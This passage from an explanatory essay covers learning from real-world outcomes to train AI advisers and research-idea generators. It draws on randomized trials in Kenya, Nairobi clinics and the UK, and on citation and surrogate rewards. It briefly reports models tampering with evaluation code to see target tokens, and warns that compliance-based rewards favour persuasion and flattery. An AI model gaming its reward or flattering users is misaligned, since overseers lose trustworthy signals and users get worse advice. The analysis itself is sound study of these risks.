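A struggling shop had an 80 percent chance of receiving the advice, so each one that did counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 shops. A healthy shop had a 20 percent chance, so each one that did counts as five. The weighted number of survivors among shops that received the advice is 240 × 1.25 + 180 × 5 = 1,200, which is 60 percent of the 2,000 shops. For shops that did not receive it, the weights are swapped, and the number is 40 × 5 + 640 × 1.25 = 1,000, or 50 percent. The developer would then score the two kinds of advice at 0.60 and 0.50 instead of 0.42 and 0.68.

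This is the importance sampling described earlier, applied to a new policy that always recommends a cut. The new policy recommends a cut with probability 1, so the ratio of new to old probabilities is 1/p(x).

### When the weights fail

The method can correct only for what the records contain. If they omit the shop's condition, every shop appears to have had a 50 percent chance of receiving the advice, so every weight is 2. The estimates then go back to 42 and 68 percent, and nothing in the remaining data would reveal the mistake.

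An AI adviser may know only what the owner typed, in which case the conversation log contains everything that influenced its recommendation. This makes it easier to tell whether the advice caused the result than it would be with a human adviser. But the log doesn't show why one owner followed the advice and another ignored it, and a developer who keeps only a few database fields from the conversation may discard the confounder.

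The advice also has to vary. If the assistant told every struggling owner to cut prices, there would be no struggling shops that hadn't received the advice to compare against, and the weight for that missing group would be one divided by zero. A developer who makes the model always give its most probable reply removes this variation.

Rare advice causes a milder form of the same problem. If only 2 of the 1,000 healthy shops were told to cut prices, each would count as 500 shops, and one closure would lower the estimated survival rate by 25 percentage points.

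Free text is the hardest case. A 200-token reply with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, so its weight would be about 10⁸⁷. No other owner will receive the same reply, so the developer has to sort replies into kinds, such as those that recommend a price cut and those that don't, and estimate the effect of each kind. But replies of the same kind can differ. One may recommend 10 percent off and give the break-even sales, while another recommends 30 percent off everything, and the estimate averages over both. It is cleaner to choose the recommendation at random first and then have the model write the reply around it, because the developer then knows the exact probability of each recommendation.

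### Ignored advice, missing reports and crowded markets

Even randomly assigned advice can produce a biased signal if results come only from people who followed it. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 shop owners to advertise, and advertising has no effect. The 400 who have savings pay for it, and 80 percent of their shops survive. The 600 without savings ignore the advice, and 50 percent of their shops survive. The survival rate is 80 percent among owners who followed the advice, but 62 percent among all who received it. Training on the first figure would teach the model to recommend things only prosperous owners can afford.

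Comparing everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't avoids this bias but understates the effect on those who followed it. If 40 percent follow the advice, and survival is 54 percent in the group offered it and 50 percent in the other, the effect on those who followed it is 4/0.4, or 10 points. This calculation assumes that the advice did nothing for owners who ignored it and that nobody in the comparison group did what it recommended. For training an assistant, the 4-point difference may be the better measure, since advice only helps if people follow it. But using it also rewards persuasion, because a model can increase the difference by getting more people to comply.

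Many results never reach the developer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week randomized test at Alibaba in which 5,940 new customer service agents handled about 2.56 million chats. Customers left about 0.39 million ratings, or 15 for every 100 chats. Reports from shop owners after six months would probably be rarer. If half the owners do well, and 30 percent of them report back compared with 10 percent of the others, three-quarters of the reports will describe a success. Training would then favor any style of reply that makes satisfied owners more likely to write in.

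Advice can also change the market it describes. If the shop owner alone dropped her price to $18 and sold 1,600 items a month, her profit would rise from $6,000 to $6,400, with 500 of the extra sales coming from nearby shops. If those shops received the same advice and matched the price, she would sell 1,100 and earn $4,400. Researchers who advised one shop in each town would measure a gain of $400 a month, but if every shop used the assistant, each would earn $1,600 less a month. To detect that loss, researchers would have to randomize whole towns, and each town would then count as little more than one observation.

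### Personal advice and well-being

A trial from the UK AI Security Institute clearly shows the difference between the effect of advice and the kind of person who follows it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a health, work or relationship problem with assistants given different instructions, and the ninth talked about hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered a second set of questions two to three weeks later.

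The advice looked good to judges. The team trained an automatic checker on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counselors, then reviewed the messages it flagged. About 0.09 percent of the assistant's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the team's safeguards replaced these before anyone saw them. In a separate study, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth, and GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure.

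In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent of people said they had followed the advice. By the follow-up, their well-being had risen by 0.11 more on the study's combined score than that of people who had not followed it. They also rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale. A developer with data only from these groups would probably conclude that the advice worked.

The hobby group's results suggest otherwise. The chatbot made suggestions there too, and the 59.5 percent of people who followed them scored 0.17 higher in well-being than those who didn't. Their ratings were about one point higher. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. When the researchers compared whole groups, as randomization allows, people who had received personal advice felt slightly worse than the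 hobby group straight after the conversation. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent range from −0.07 to 0.04.

Access to personal details slightly raised the share of people who followed the advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. It also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05 compared with advice given without those details, but not beyond the level of the hobby group. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the assistant had flattered them. This is only a correlation, but it should worry developers who use compliance as a reward.

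The trial compared two kinds of conversation with a chatbot, so it can't show whether either is better than no conversation. It also covered only one session with one model, and general well-being may be too broad a measure for advice about, say, a job application. Still, a company could easily collect data on compliance and on later satisfaction among people who followed the advice. Both signals favored the advice, while the randomized comparison found no benefit.

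### Business advice in Kenya

The closest real counterpart to the shop owner's situation is a trial with small businesses in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. They gave a random half access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo because owners rarely use such guides. Without a placebo, any gain in the assistant group might have come merely from prompting owners to think about their businesses, or to report the improvement they thought the researchers wanted.

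Average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose 37 percent, from 19,010 shillings before the trial to 25,987 during it. The placebo group's profit also rose, by 28 percent, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings. The assistant's own records would show only the first increase, and so would make it look much more successful than the comparison does. Otis and colleagues adjusted for each owner's earlier results and estimated an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations on an index of revenue and profit, with a 95 percent range from −0.06 to 0.16.

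That average combined opposite effects. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the performance of businesses that had been below the median by nearly 10 percent, while those above it may have gained more than 15 percent. The loss is better established than the gain. In Otis and colleagues' online appendix, the p-values, corrected for the number of comparisons, are 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones. A reward based on the average would have barely penalized the assistant, despite the harm to the weaker businesses.

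The weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker businesses in the placebo group, 41 percent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes. Access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. The stronger businesses tended to pick more specific suggestions, such as a way to get power during blackouts. The team didn't randomize individual suggestions, so the trial can't prove that discounts caused the losses. But the pattern fits the shop owner's case, in which "lower your prices" was plausible advice that ignored her margins.

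Owners' opinions did not clearly reveal a problem with the assistant's advice. In the surveys, owners said how easy it had been to get business advice and how good and relevant it was. Having the assistant did not consistently change these answers among either weaker or stronger businesses. The questions covered advice from every source, so they may have been too general to detect a problem with the assistant's.

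To check whether the advice influenced what owners did, Otis and colleagues compared the words in the assistant's answers with the words owners used to describe their changes. The owner's question is a confounder, because someone who asks about poultry will get answers about poultry and may have been about to buy chickens anyway. The assistant had no information about an owner beyond the WhatsApp messages, so the team argued that controlling for the question would isolate the effect of the answer. When a word appeared in the answers, the owner's account was 4.15 percentage points more likely to include it. Controlling for whether the word was also in the question reduced this to 2.80 points, so about a third of the apparent influence came from the question.

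This analysis examines only words and doesn't estimate how each suggestion affected profit. The average owner received more than 20 suggestions, and even sorting them is awkward, with "Loyalty Program", "Loyalty Programs" and "Customer Loyalty Program" appearing as separate entries among the most common categories. A developer who rewarded the whole conversation when profits rose would reinforce the generic discount suggestions along with the useful detail.

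Some trials of business help measure an outcome that comes before profits, such as the grade given to a business plan. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with an AI tool called Vantage wrote business plans that scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for students who didn't. The comparison included 52 students, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The Kenyan results show that such judgments may reveal little about profits.

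### Clinical advice in Nairobi

Medicine has a longer tradition of measuring what happens to people after a decision. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. During a visit, GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides whether to follow the tool's advice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship.

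*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The research team came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. The results became less favorable as the measure moved from opinion towards patients' health. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75 percent called the effect substantial. When GPT-4.1 graded the visit records, it found 22 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while independent physicians found 13 percent fewer. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

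A randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics then used patients' health as its main measure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first in the world to do this for generative AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and counted treatment failures within 14 days among 9,347 patients.

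Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. When officers had the tool, the odds that the experts judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high, and the odds for the diagnosis 1.74 times. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the small disadvantage became an apparent benefit. The adjusted odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a 95 percent range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 8.6 percent of the other group's, while another supplied 1.9 percent of the AI group's and 13 percent of the other group's. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to have a treatment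 failure for other reasons, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was, as the pooled survival rates did with the price advice. Randomization prevents such imbalances only on average, and with only 103 officers, large ones can still occur by chance.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. The experts based their ratings on documentation, and a tool that comments on notes can improve the notes more than the care. Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts judged 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5 percent of them and partly followed another 57.3 percent. A training signal based on patients' recovery would penalize the model for advice that nobody carried out.

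Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child instead of sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The trial might not have counted a missed defect as a treatment failure if the child seemed well two weeks later. But reporters are more likely to hear about cases like this than about visits in which the tool made no difference, so these stories can't show how often it helps.

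Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes another trial, a randomized study of patients who consult AI themselves. Asking AI about symptoms led to no better health decisions than other methods, such as an internet search. The study did not follow anyone's health afterwards.

### What limits randomizing for training

Online retailers can run very large randomized experiments. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments on seven uses of generative AI at one firm, each with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. The outcome was sales, which a retailer records automatically.

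Running the AI is cheap in advice trials as well. In Nairobi, the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and one of the Kenya trial's authors told Columbia Business School that the business assistant costs only a few dollars per participant once developed. Measuring the outcomes costs far more. Otis and colleagues ran seven rounds of performance surveys over more than five months, and Agweyu and colleagues screened 17,626 patients. Rare outcomes cost even more to measure because they require larger trials. Simulations after the Nairobi trial suggested that detecting modest differences in events such as hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients.

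All this work produces one comparison between two versions of a service, but training needs a signal about many different replies, and new comparisons as the model changes. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one moment, because newer models are likely to reason better.

The need for consent limits the evidence further. Both the clinical officers and the patients in Nairobi gave written consent. The team excluded 570 patients because their officers had not consented, and 322 others declined to take part. People who needed emergency care or couldn't be reached by phone were not eligible. A company could randomize its commercial assistant's advice without asking users, but they presumably expect the best answer it can give. If the company tells them the recommendation was chosen at random, they may follow it less often, which would change the result. Competitors who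 lose customers to a shop that received advice are not asked for consent.

The strongest objection to such trials is that they can harm participants. In the invented example, withholding the price advice from 1,000 shops as a comparison group would cause about 100 extra closures. Otis and colleagues' trial left weaker businesses worse off. They defend it on the ground of equipoise, which means real uncertainty beforehand about which option is better. They argue that testing the assistant on a few hundred informed volunteers was more ethical than letting millions adopt it or go without it before it had been tested.

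That defense works for a single trial but weakens as training proceeds. Once the results favor one recommendation, there is less uncertainty to justify giving people the other, but the weighting method still requires that some people receive it. High stakes also limit what a trial can test. Luettgau and colleagues write that it would be ethically very challenging to deliberately vary the severity of people's problems. They also screened out potentially harmful replies, so their trial doesn't show what effects those replies would have had.

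Randomizing is least risky when two recommendations seem about equally good, such as raising the price of one product or another by 2 percent. But any real difference between them is likely to be small, so the developer needs data from more shops to measure it reliably.

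## Research ideas judged before and after they are tried

Owners in the Kenyan trial chose which suggestions to follow. With research ideas, a team can instead pay people to carry out each idea, and have experts score it before and after the work. The difference between the two scores is the most direct measurement so far of the gap between how good an idea seems and how good it turns out to be.

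### Forty-three ideas carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up on an earlier experiment in which experts and an AI agent had proposed new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers had scored the AI's ideas higher. The team recruited 43 researchers to try the ideas out. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. Twenty-four ideas came from the AI and 19 from experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code.

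The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work. The last two columns are p-values, corrected for the number of comparisons. The first tests whether the two groups' scores changed by different amounts, and the second whether the groups differed at the end.

| Measure | Expert ideas | AI ideas | p, change | p, final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.586 |
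| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

Scores for AI ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than scores for expert ideas did. AI ideas also had lower final scores on all four measures, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once.

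Si and colleagues also ran a test that treated all 181 reviews as separate observations, in which expert ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, and if its experiments went badly, all of them would tend to mark it down. Their reviews contain less information than the same number of reviews of different projects, so the test that counts each idea once is safer.

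On effectiveness, AI ideas lost significantly more points than expert ideas, by a margin of 1.83. They scored 1.17 points higher than expert ideas before being tried and 0.66 points lower afterwards, but only the initial lead was significant on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

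Early scores also poorly predicted the later scores of individual ideas. Most of the correlations were weak, and the one for the excitement of AI ideas was moderately negative. A developer who used early scores as a reward would have cheap labels that hardly predicted results. The later scores cost about $2,900 per idea in wages, bonuses and reviewing fees, excluding computing costs.

### Why the scores fell

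The evidence mostly suggests that the researchers didn't spoil the AI's ideas while carrying them out. They made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details such as the choice of dataset, and reviewers rated the two groups almost equally faithful to the original ideas. One kind of change affected only AI ideas: for six of them, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation of a model's output with automatic evaluation to save time and money. An early reviewer had been excited by one of these ideas because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions. A plan that takes too much time or money is arguably also a fault in the idea, since the instructions had asked for projects that would fit into three months.

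Researchers spent less time on AI ideas than on expert ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. They may have tried less hard, or the ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups, which makes a large difference in effort less likely.

Reviewers also considered different things before and after the ideas were tried. Beforehand they often assumed that a method would work, and one called an AI idea a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". Afterwards nearly all of them considered the measured performance, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Stricter standards for a finished paper would lower the scores of both expert and AI ideas. The overall score of expert ideas did fall by 0.63, but that of AI ideas fell three times as far, which suggests that the AI ideas had more faults that only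 an experiment could expose.

The later scores are still opinions. The AI ideas lost a full point on novelty, even though a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps the disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinion of the ideas' other qualities too.

### Proposals from newer models

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may be different for current systems. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between April 2025 and September 2026, most of them small or inexpensive. AI agents searched literature published through the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote research proposals. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which.

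The proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but 9 points lower on expected success. The newer models could evidently write a convincing proposal, but reviewers doubted that the methods would work.

Nobody carried out these proposals, so the success scores are predictions, and in the earlier study such predictions were too generous to AI ideas. The standard of comparison was also higher, because the ideas in the 2026 papers had presumably worked, while the experts in the earlier study wrote theirs on request. Reviewers also guessed that 86 percent of the proposals came from an AI, which may have affected their scores.

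### Experiments as a reward

Paying people to carry out ideas is too slow and expensive for training. But many experiments in AI research are computer programs, which a language model can write. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns ideas into experimental results. One model proposes an idea in plain language. The same model or another then writes ten versions of the necessary code changes, revising each version up to two times if it doesn't fit the existing program. The first version that fits goes to a computing cluster, which runs the experiment and returns a score.

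The team set two tasks. In the first, ideas had to improve on GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, for teaching a small model competition maths within a fixed time. Standard GRPO reached 48.0 percent accuracy on problems kept out of training. In the second task, ideas had to shorten the 35.9 minutes it took to train a small language model to a set loss. Si and colleagues protected the scoring code because, during development, models had several times altered the network so that it had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

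They first used the scores to guide a search, without training the model that wrote the ideas. In each round, the model's prompt included results from earlier rounds. Some prompts asked for variations on ideas that had beaten the starting program, and others asked for completely new ideas. On the second task, the search worked better than picking the best of an equal number of ideas written without feedback.

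On the maths task, the search found an idea that reached 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent reached by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. The idea simplified GRPO and tuned its settings. On the second task, the search cut the time to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had already cut it to 2.1 minutes.

Si and colleagues chose the 69.4 percent result as the best of about 500 attempts, using the same problems they measured it on, so the result is probably partly luck. They didn't test whether the winning ideas also work with other data or larger models.

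Next they trained Qwen3-30B to write better ideas, using each idea's experimental score as the reward, or 0 if the code failed. On the maths task, the model wrote 256 ideas per round, and their average score rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds. The best score per round went up and down without improving.

Both averages are lower than the unmodified program's 48.0 percent because failed code counts as zero. In the earlier search, ideas that ran scored about 45 percent on average. If that was also true here, the increase from 56 to 76 percent in the share of ideas that ran could explain the whole gain.

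### Why the model settled on simple ideas

A reward for the average result makes ambitious ideas look bad. Consider two invented kinds of idea for the maths task:

| | Safe idea | Ambitious idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the code runs | 95% | 40% |
| Accuracy if it runs | 49% | Usually 45%, but 65% one time in 20 |
| Average reward | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Scores of 65% in 256 attempts | None | About 5 |

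The safe idea receives more than twice as much reward on average as the ambitious one, so training favors it, even though only the ambitious idea ever produces a large improvement.

Something similar happened in the experiment, where ideas that the model had reasoned about at length were more likely to fail to run, and its reasoning quickly became shorter during training. On the second task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard component of the network for another or averaging the network's parameters over several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were, so the model rarely tried anything unusual and had little chance of finding unusual ideas that worked.

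Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalizing ideas that resembled one another. They saw no clear gains early on, so they stopped those runs.

A high average is the right goal for the shop owner, who can act on only one recommendation, but a model that produces mostly wrong ideas and an occasional brilliant one is more useful to a laboratory that can test 256 ideas and keep one.

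### Citations as a late reward

In most fields a program cannot run the experiment, but citation records already exist for millions of published papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as an outcome signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*.

Older papers and papers in busy fields get more citations whatever their quality, so the team paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labeled the one with more citations as the winner. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 80 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs. A model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates and received a reward of 1 for picking the winner.

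Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on pairs it had not seen, and from 71.7 to 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. A prediction counted as correct only if the model made the right choice whichever paper came first. The main test pairs had wider citation gaps than the training pairs, which probably made them easier. Each gap was at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count.

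Tong and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to recognise famous laboratories or popular topics. It never saw authors' names, but it might have inferred them from the text. On pairs linked to the same academic, and on pairs with closely matched topics, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The trained model also predicted which of two conference submissions had better reviews (88.5 percent accuracy) and which of two papers had attracted more attention online (86.3 percent). It may have learned to recognise good research, or only what researchers find appealing.

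The team then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. By majority vote, three large language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's 81.5 percent of the time.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. A model trained with the same judge before the judge's citation training still won 73.0 percent of its comparisons. The citation training added 8.5 points, as measured by other AI judges, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

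Another weakness of the judge was that it learned from abstracts, which often report results, but had to grade ideas that had none. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to avoid this in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, a September study. They instructed a language model to extract the research goal and the idea from each of 100,000 computer science papers and leave out the results. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, from at most 0.32 to 40 or more. They then trained a reward model to predict the level from the goal and the idea, and used the prediction as a reward for writing new ideas.

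The reward model predicted the exact level 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 and about 20 percent for guessing. It was within one level 90.6 percent of the time. During training, each idea was compared only with others for the same goal, so it could not score higher just because its topic was popular. But each paper in the data came with its own goal, so the reward model had rarely if ever been trained on two ideas for the same goal.

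Dividing citations by a paper's age is also a crude correction. A paper with 100 citations in its first five years and 20 in the next ten would average 20 a year after five years and 8 a year after fifteen. It would drop from the second-highest level to the middle one, although the idea was the same.

Kale and colleagues asked three AI judges whether each new idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea. By majority vote, the judges rated 51.7 percent of the trained model's ideas as impactful, up from 30.7 percent before training. Individual judges accepted between 19.9 and 81.8 percent of the trained model's ideas, so the comparison with the untrained model is more informative than the percentage itself. One published example counted as impactful even though the trained model claimed that its design, which nobody had built, achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark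 datasets".

Citations also reflect a paper's visibility, its authors' institutions and which approaches are in fashion, as Kale and colleagues acknowledge. Some important papers receive few citations for years. A bigger problem for training is that failed ideas seldom become papers, so most have no citation record. A model trained on these records can learn which successful ideas attracted attention, but the records include few ideas that looked good and didn't work.

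### Matching new ideas to later papers

An idea that an AI has just written has no citations, so Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, borrowed them from similar papers that appeared later. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it first retrieved papers from before June 2023. Software then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published over the next 30 months, and counted a paper as a match if its text was at least 0.96 similar to the idea on a scale where 1 means identical. Each matching paper received the score

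0.6 × c + 0.4 × v,

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea took the score of its best match, or 0 if it had none.

Ideas written with retrieved papers averaged 0.297 for later impact, and ideas written without them averaged 0.119. An AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with retrieved papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on later impact, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation for the other ideas was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

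The scoring method makes a negative correlation likely even if the judge is good. An idea scores above zero only if it closely resembles something other researchers were about to publish, so an original idea that nobody pursued scores 0 however good it is. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether an idea anticipated real research.

The score also depends less on citations than it seems to. The median for ideas written with retrieved papers was 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 that any paper at a leading conference gets. A typical idea therefore appears to have scored well because at least one of its matches was at such a conference. These ideas had 9.0 matches on average, against 3.3 for the others. If one paper in four appeared at a leading conference, and matches were independent, an idea would have a 25 percent chance of getting the 0.4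 with one match and a 92 percent chance with nine, so ideas in crowded areas would score higher regardless of their quality.

Nearly all similarities fell between 0.91 and 0.98, so small changes to the cutoff matter. The first set had a higher average than the second at every cutoff tested, but the ratio rose from 1.1 at a cutoff of 0.93 to 3.8 at 0.965.

High similarity may also mean only that the idea and the paper address the same problem. Zhong and colleagues compared proposals with later papers part by part. In one set of proposals on machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout addressed the same problem as 10 percent of the later papers but proposed the same approach as fewer than 1 percent.

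Llama 3.3 may also have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because its training text runs to December 2023, six months into the period the later papers come from. Jiang describes those months as a safety margin, but one of the study's best matches, the image-generation method IP-Adapter, came out in August 2023.

Some independent evidence suggests that proposals without a human counterpart are weaker. Reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study gave proposals with a counterpart 54 out of 100 for expected success, and those without one 47. But each group had only 48 proposals, and these scores are also predictions.

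### Predicting which idea will win

Leaderboards measure how well ideas work more directly than citations do, because they record how different methods performed on the same test. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards for language tasks. They removed the results and the methods' names from the descriptions, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict which idea had scored higher. One version answered directly, and another was trained to reason before answering, first on sample explanations and then with reinforcement learning.

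| Test pairs | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 77.1% | 71.4% | GPT-5: 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 or later | 45.7% | 49.1% | GPT-5: 46.0% |
| Another team's pairs | 63.4% | 67.5% | GPT-4.1 with retrieval: 51.4% |

A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25 percent, and one that always picks the first idea would score 0. But a model that always picks the longer description would choose the same idea in both orders, and would score about 50 percent if length were unrelated to success. The results for other fields are therefore no better than consistent guessing could achieve. The third row is more encouraging, because another team built that test by a different method and its ideas did not overlap with the training data.

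Even on language tasks, accuracy was higher when the two ideas' results were further apart. The version that answered directly was right on 85.6 percent of pairs whose results differed by about two standard deviations, but on 70.9 percent of pairs that differed by about one. A laboratory choosing between two promising ideas would more often face pairs with the smaller difference.

The models sometimes predicted correctly without giving good reasons. The version with the best results in the last two rows gave shorter and shorter explanations during training. It sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A version trained without sample explanations stopped explaining its choices. When Mule and colleagues penalized short replies, it repeated the same few sentences before answering.

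On the easiest pairs, most of the trained versions were more accurate when the newer idea had won. Mule and colleagues suggest that this is because newer ideas are often stronger. Favoring the newer idea works on a leaderboard that covers many years, but it doesn't help choose among ideas that a model wrote at the same time.

Every idea in the data had also worked well enough for somebody to report its score, so these pairs contain few outright failures. Mule and colleagues propose using their predictor to shortlist ideas or to reward the models that write them, but they haven't yet tested it in either role. As a reward, it would be as open to reward hacking as any other reward model.

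## Replacing the late result with an earlier signal

A developer can use citation records without waiting because other researchers have already responded to the papers. New advice to a shop owner has no such record, and its result takes six months to appear. A developer who can't wait that long can predict the result from early measurements, watch what users do next, simulate the result, or grade the assistant's reasoning. In each case the model trains on a substitute for the result, and it will learn to score higher on that substitute whether or not the shop's profits rise.

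### Predicting profits from early measurements

Cancer researchers often measure whether a tumor shrinks, because survival takes years to measure. Statisticians call such an early measurement a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several surrogates into a single prediction of the late result.

To use their method on shop advice, a developer would start with old records that contain both early measurements and profits six months later. From these she would estimate a function

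μ(s, x) = average late profit of shops with early measurements s and characteristics x.

She would then run a new randomized trial of the advice, take the early measurements after a few weeks, and enter them into μ. The difference in average predicted profit between the two groups is the estimated effect of the advice.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training program in California. Employment rates in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate. Researchers would have needed about 2.4 times as many people in the trial to make the direct estimate as precise. The estimate from early data is more precise because it leaves out the random events of later years, which the early measurements can't predict.

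The method depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. The first is that the trial assigns the advice fairly, which randomization ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that shops with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same average late profit whether or not they received the advice. The third, comparability, is that early measurements predict late profits in the same way in the old records as in the new trial.

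Surrogacy usually requires that a treatment affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the index to price discounts. In that case, surrogacy required that the discounts affect long-term revenue and customer retention only through things the company had already observed, such as how much content customers consumed and what they spent early on.

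### A price cut that raises the index

Suppose the index for the shop uses only first-week sales. The old records come from shops that kept their price at $20 and earned $6 on each item. A shop that sold 250 items a week earned $6,000 over four weeks, and each additional item sold per week added $24 to that total.

The owner cuts her price to $18 and sells 300 items in the first week. The index predicts a profit of 300 × $24, or $7,200, which is $1,200 more than before. But she now earns only $4 an item, so if sales continue at the first week's rate, her actual profit will be $4,800, or $1,200 less than before. A developer who used the index as a reward would reinforce advice that cost her money.

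Surrogacy fails here because two shops with 300 first-week sales each earn different profits if one of them cut its price to reach that number. An action can also improve the early measurement but worsen the late result, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

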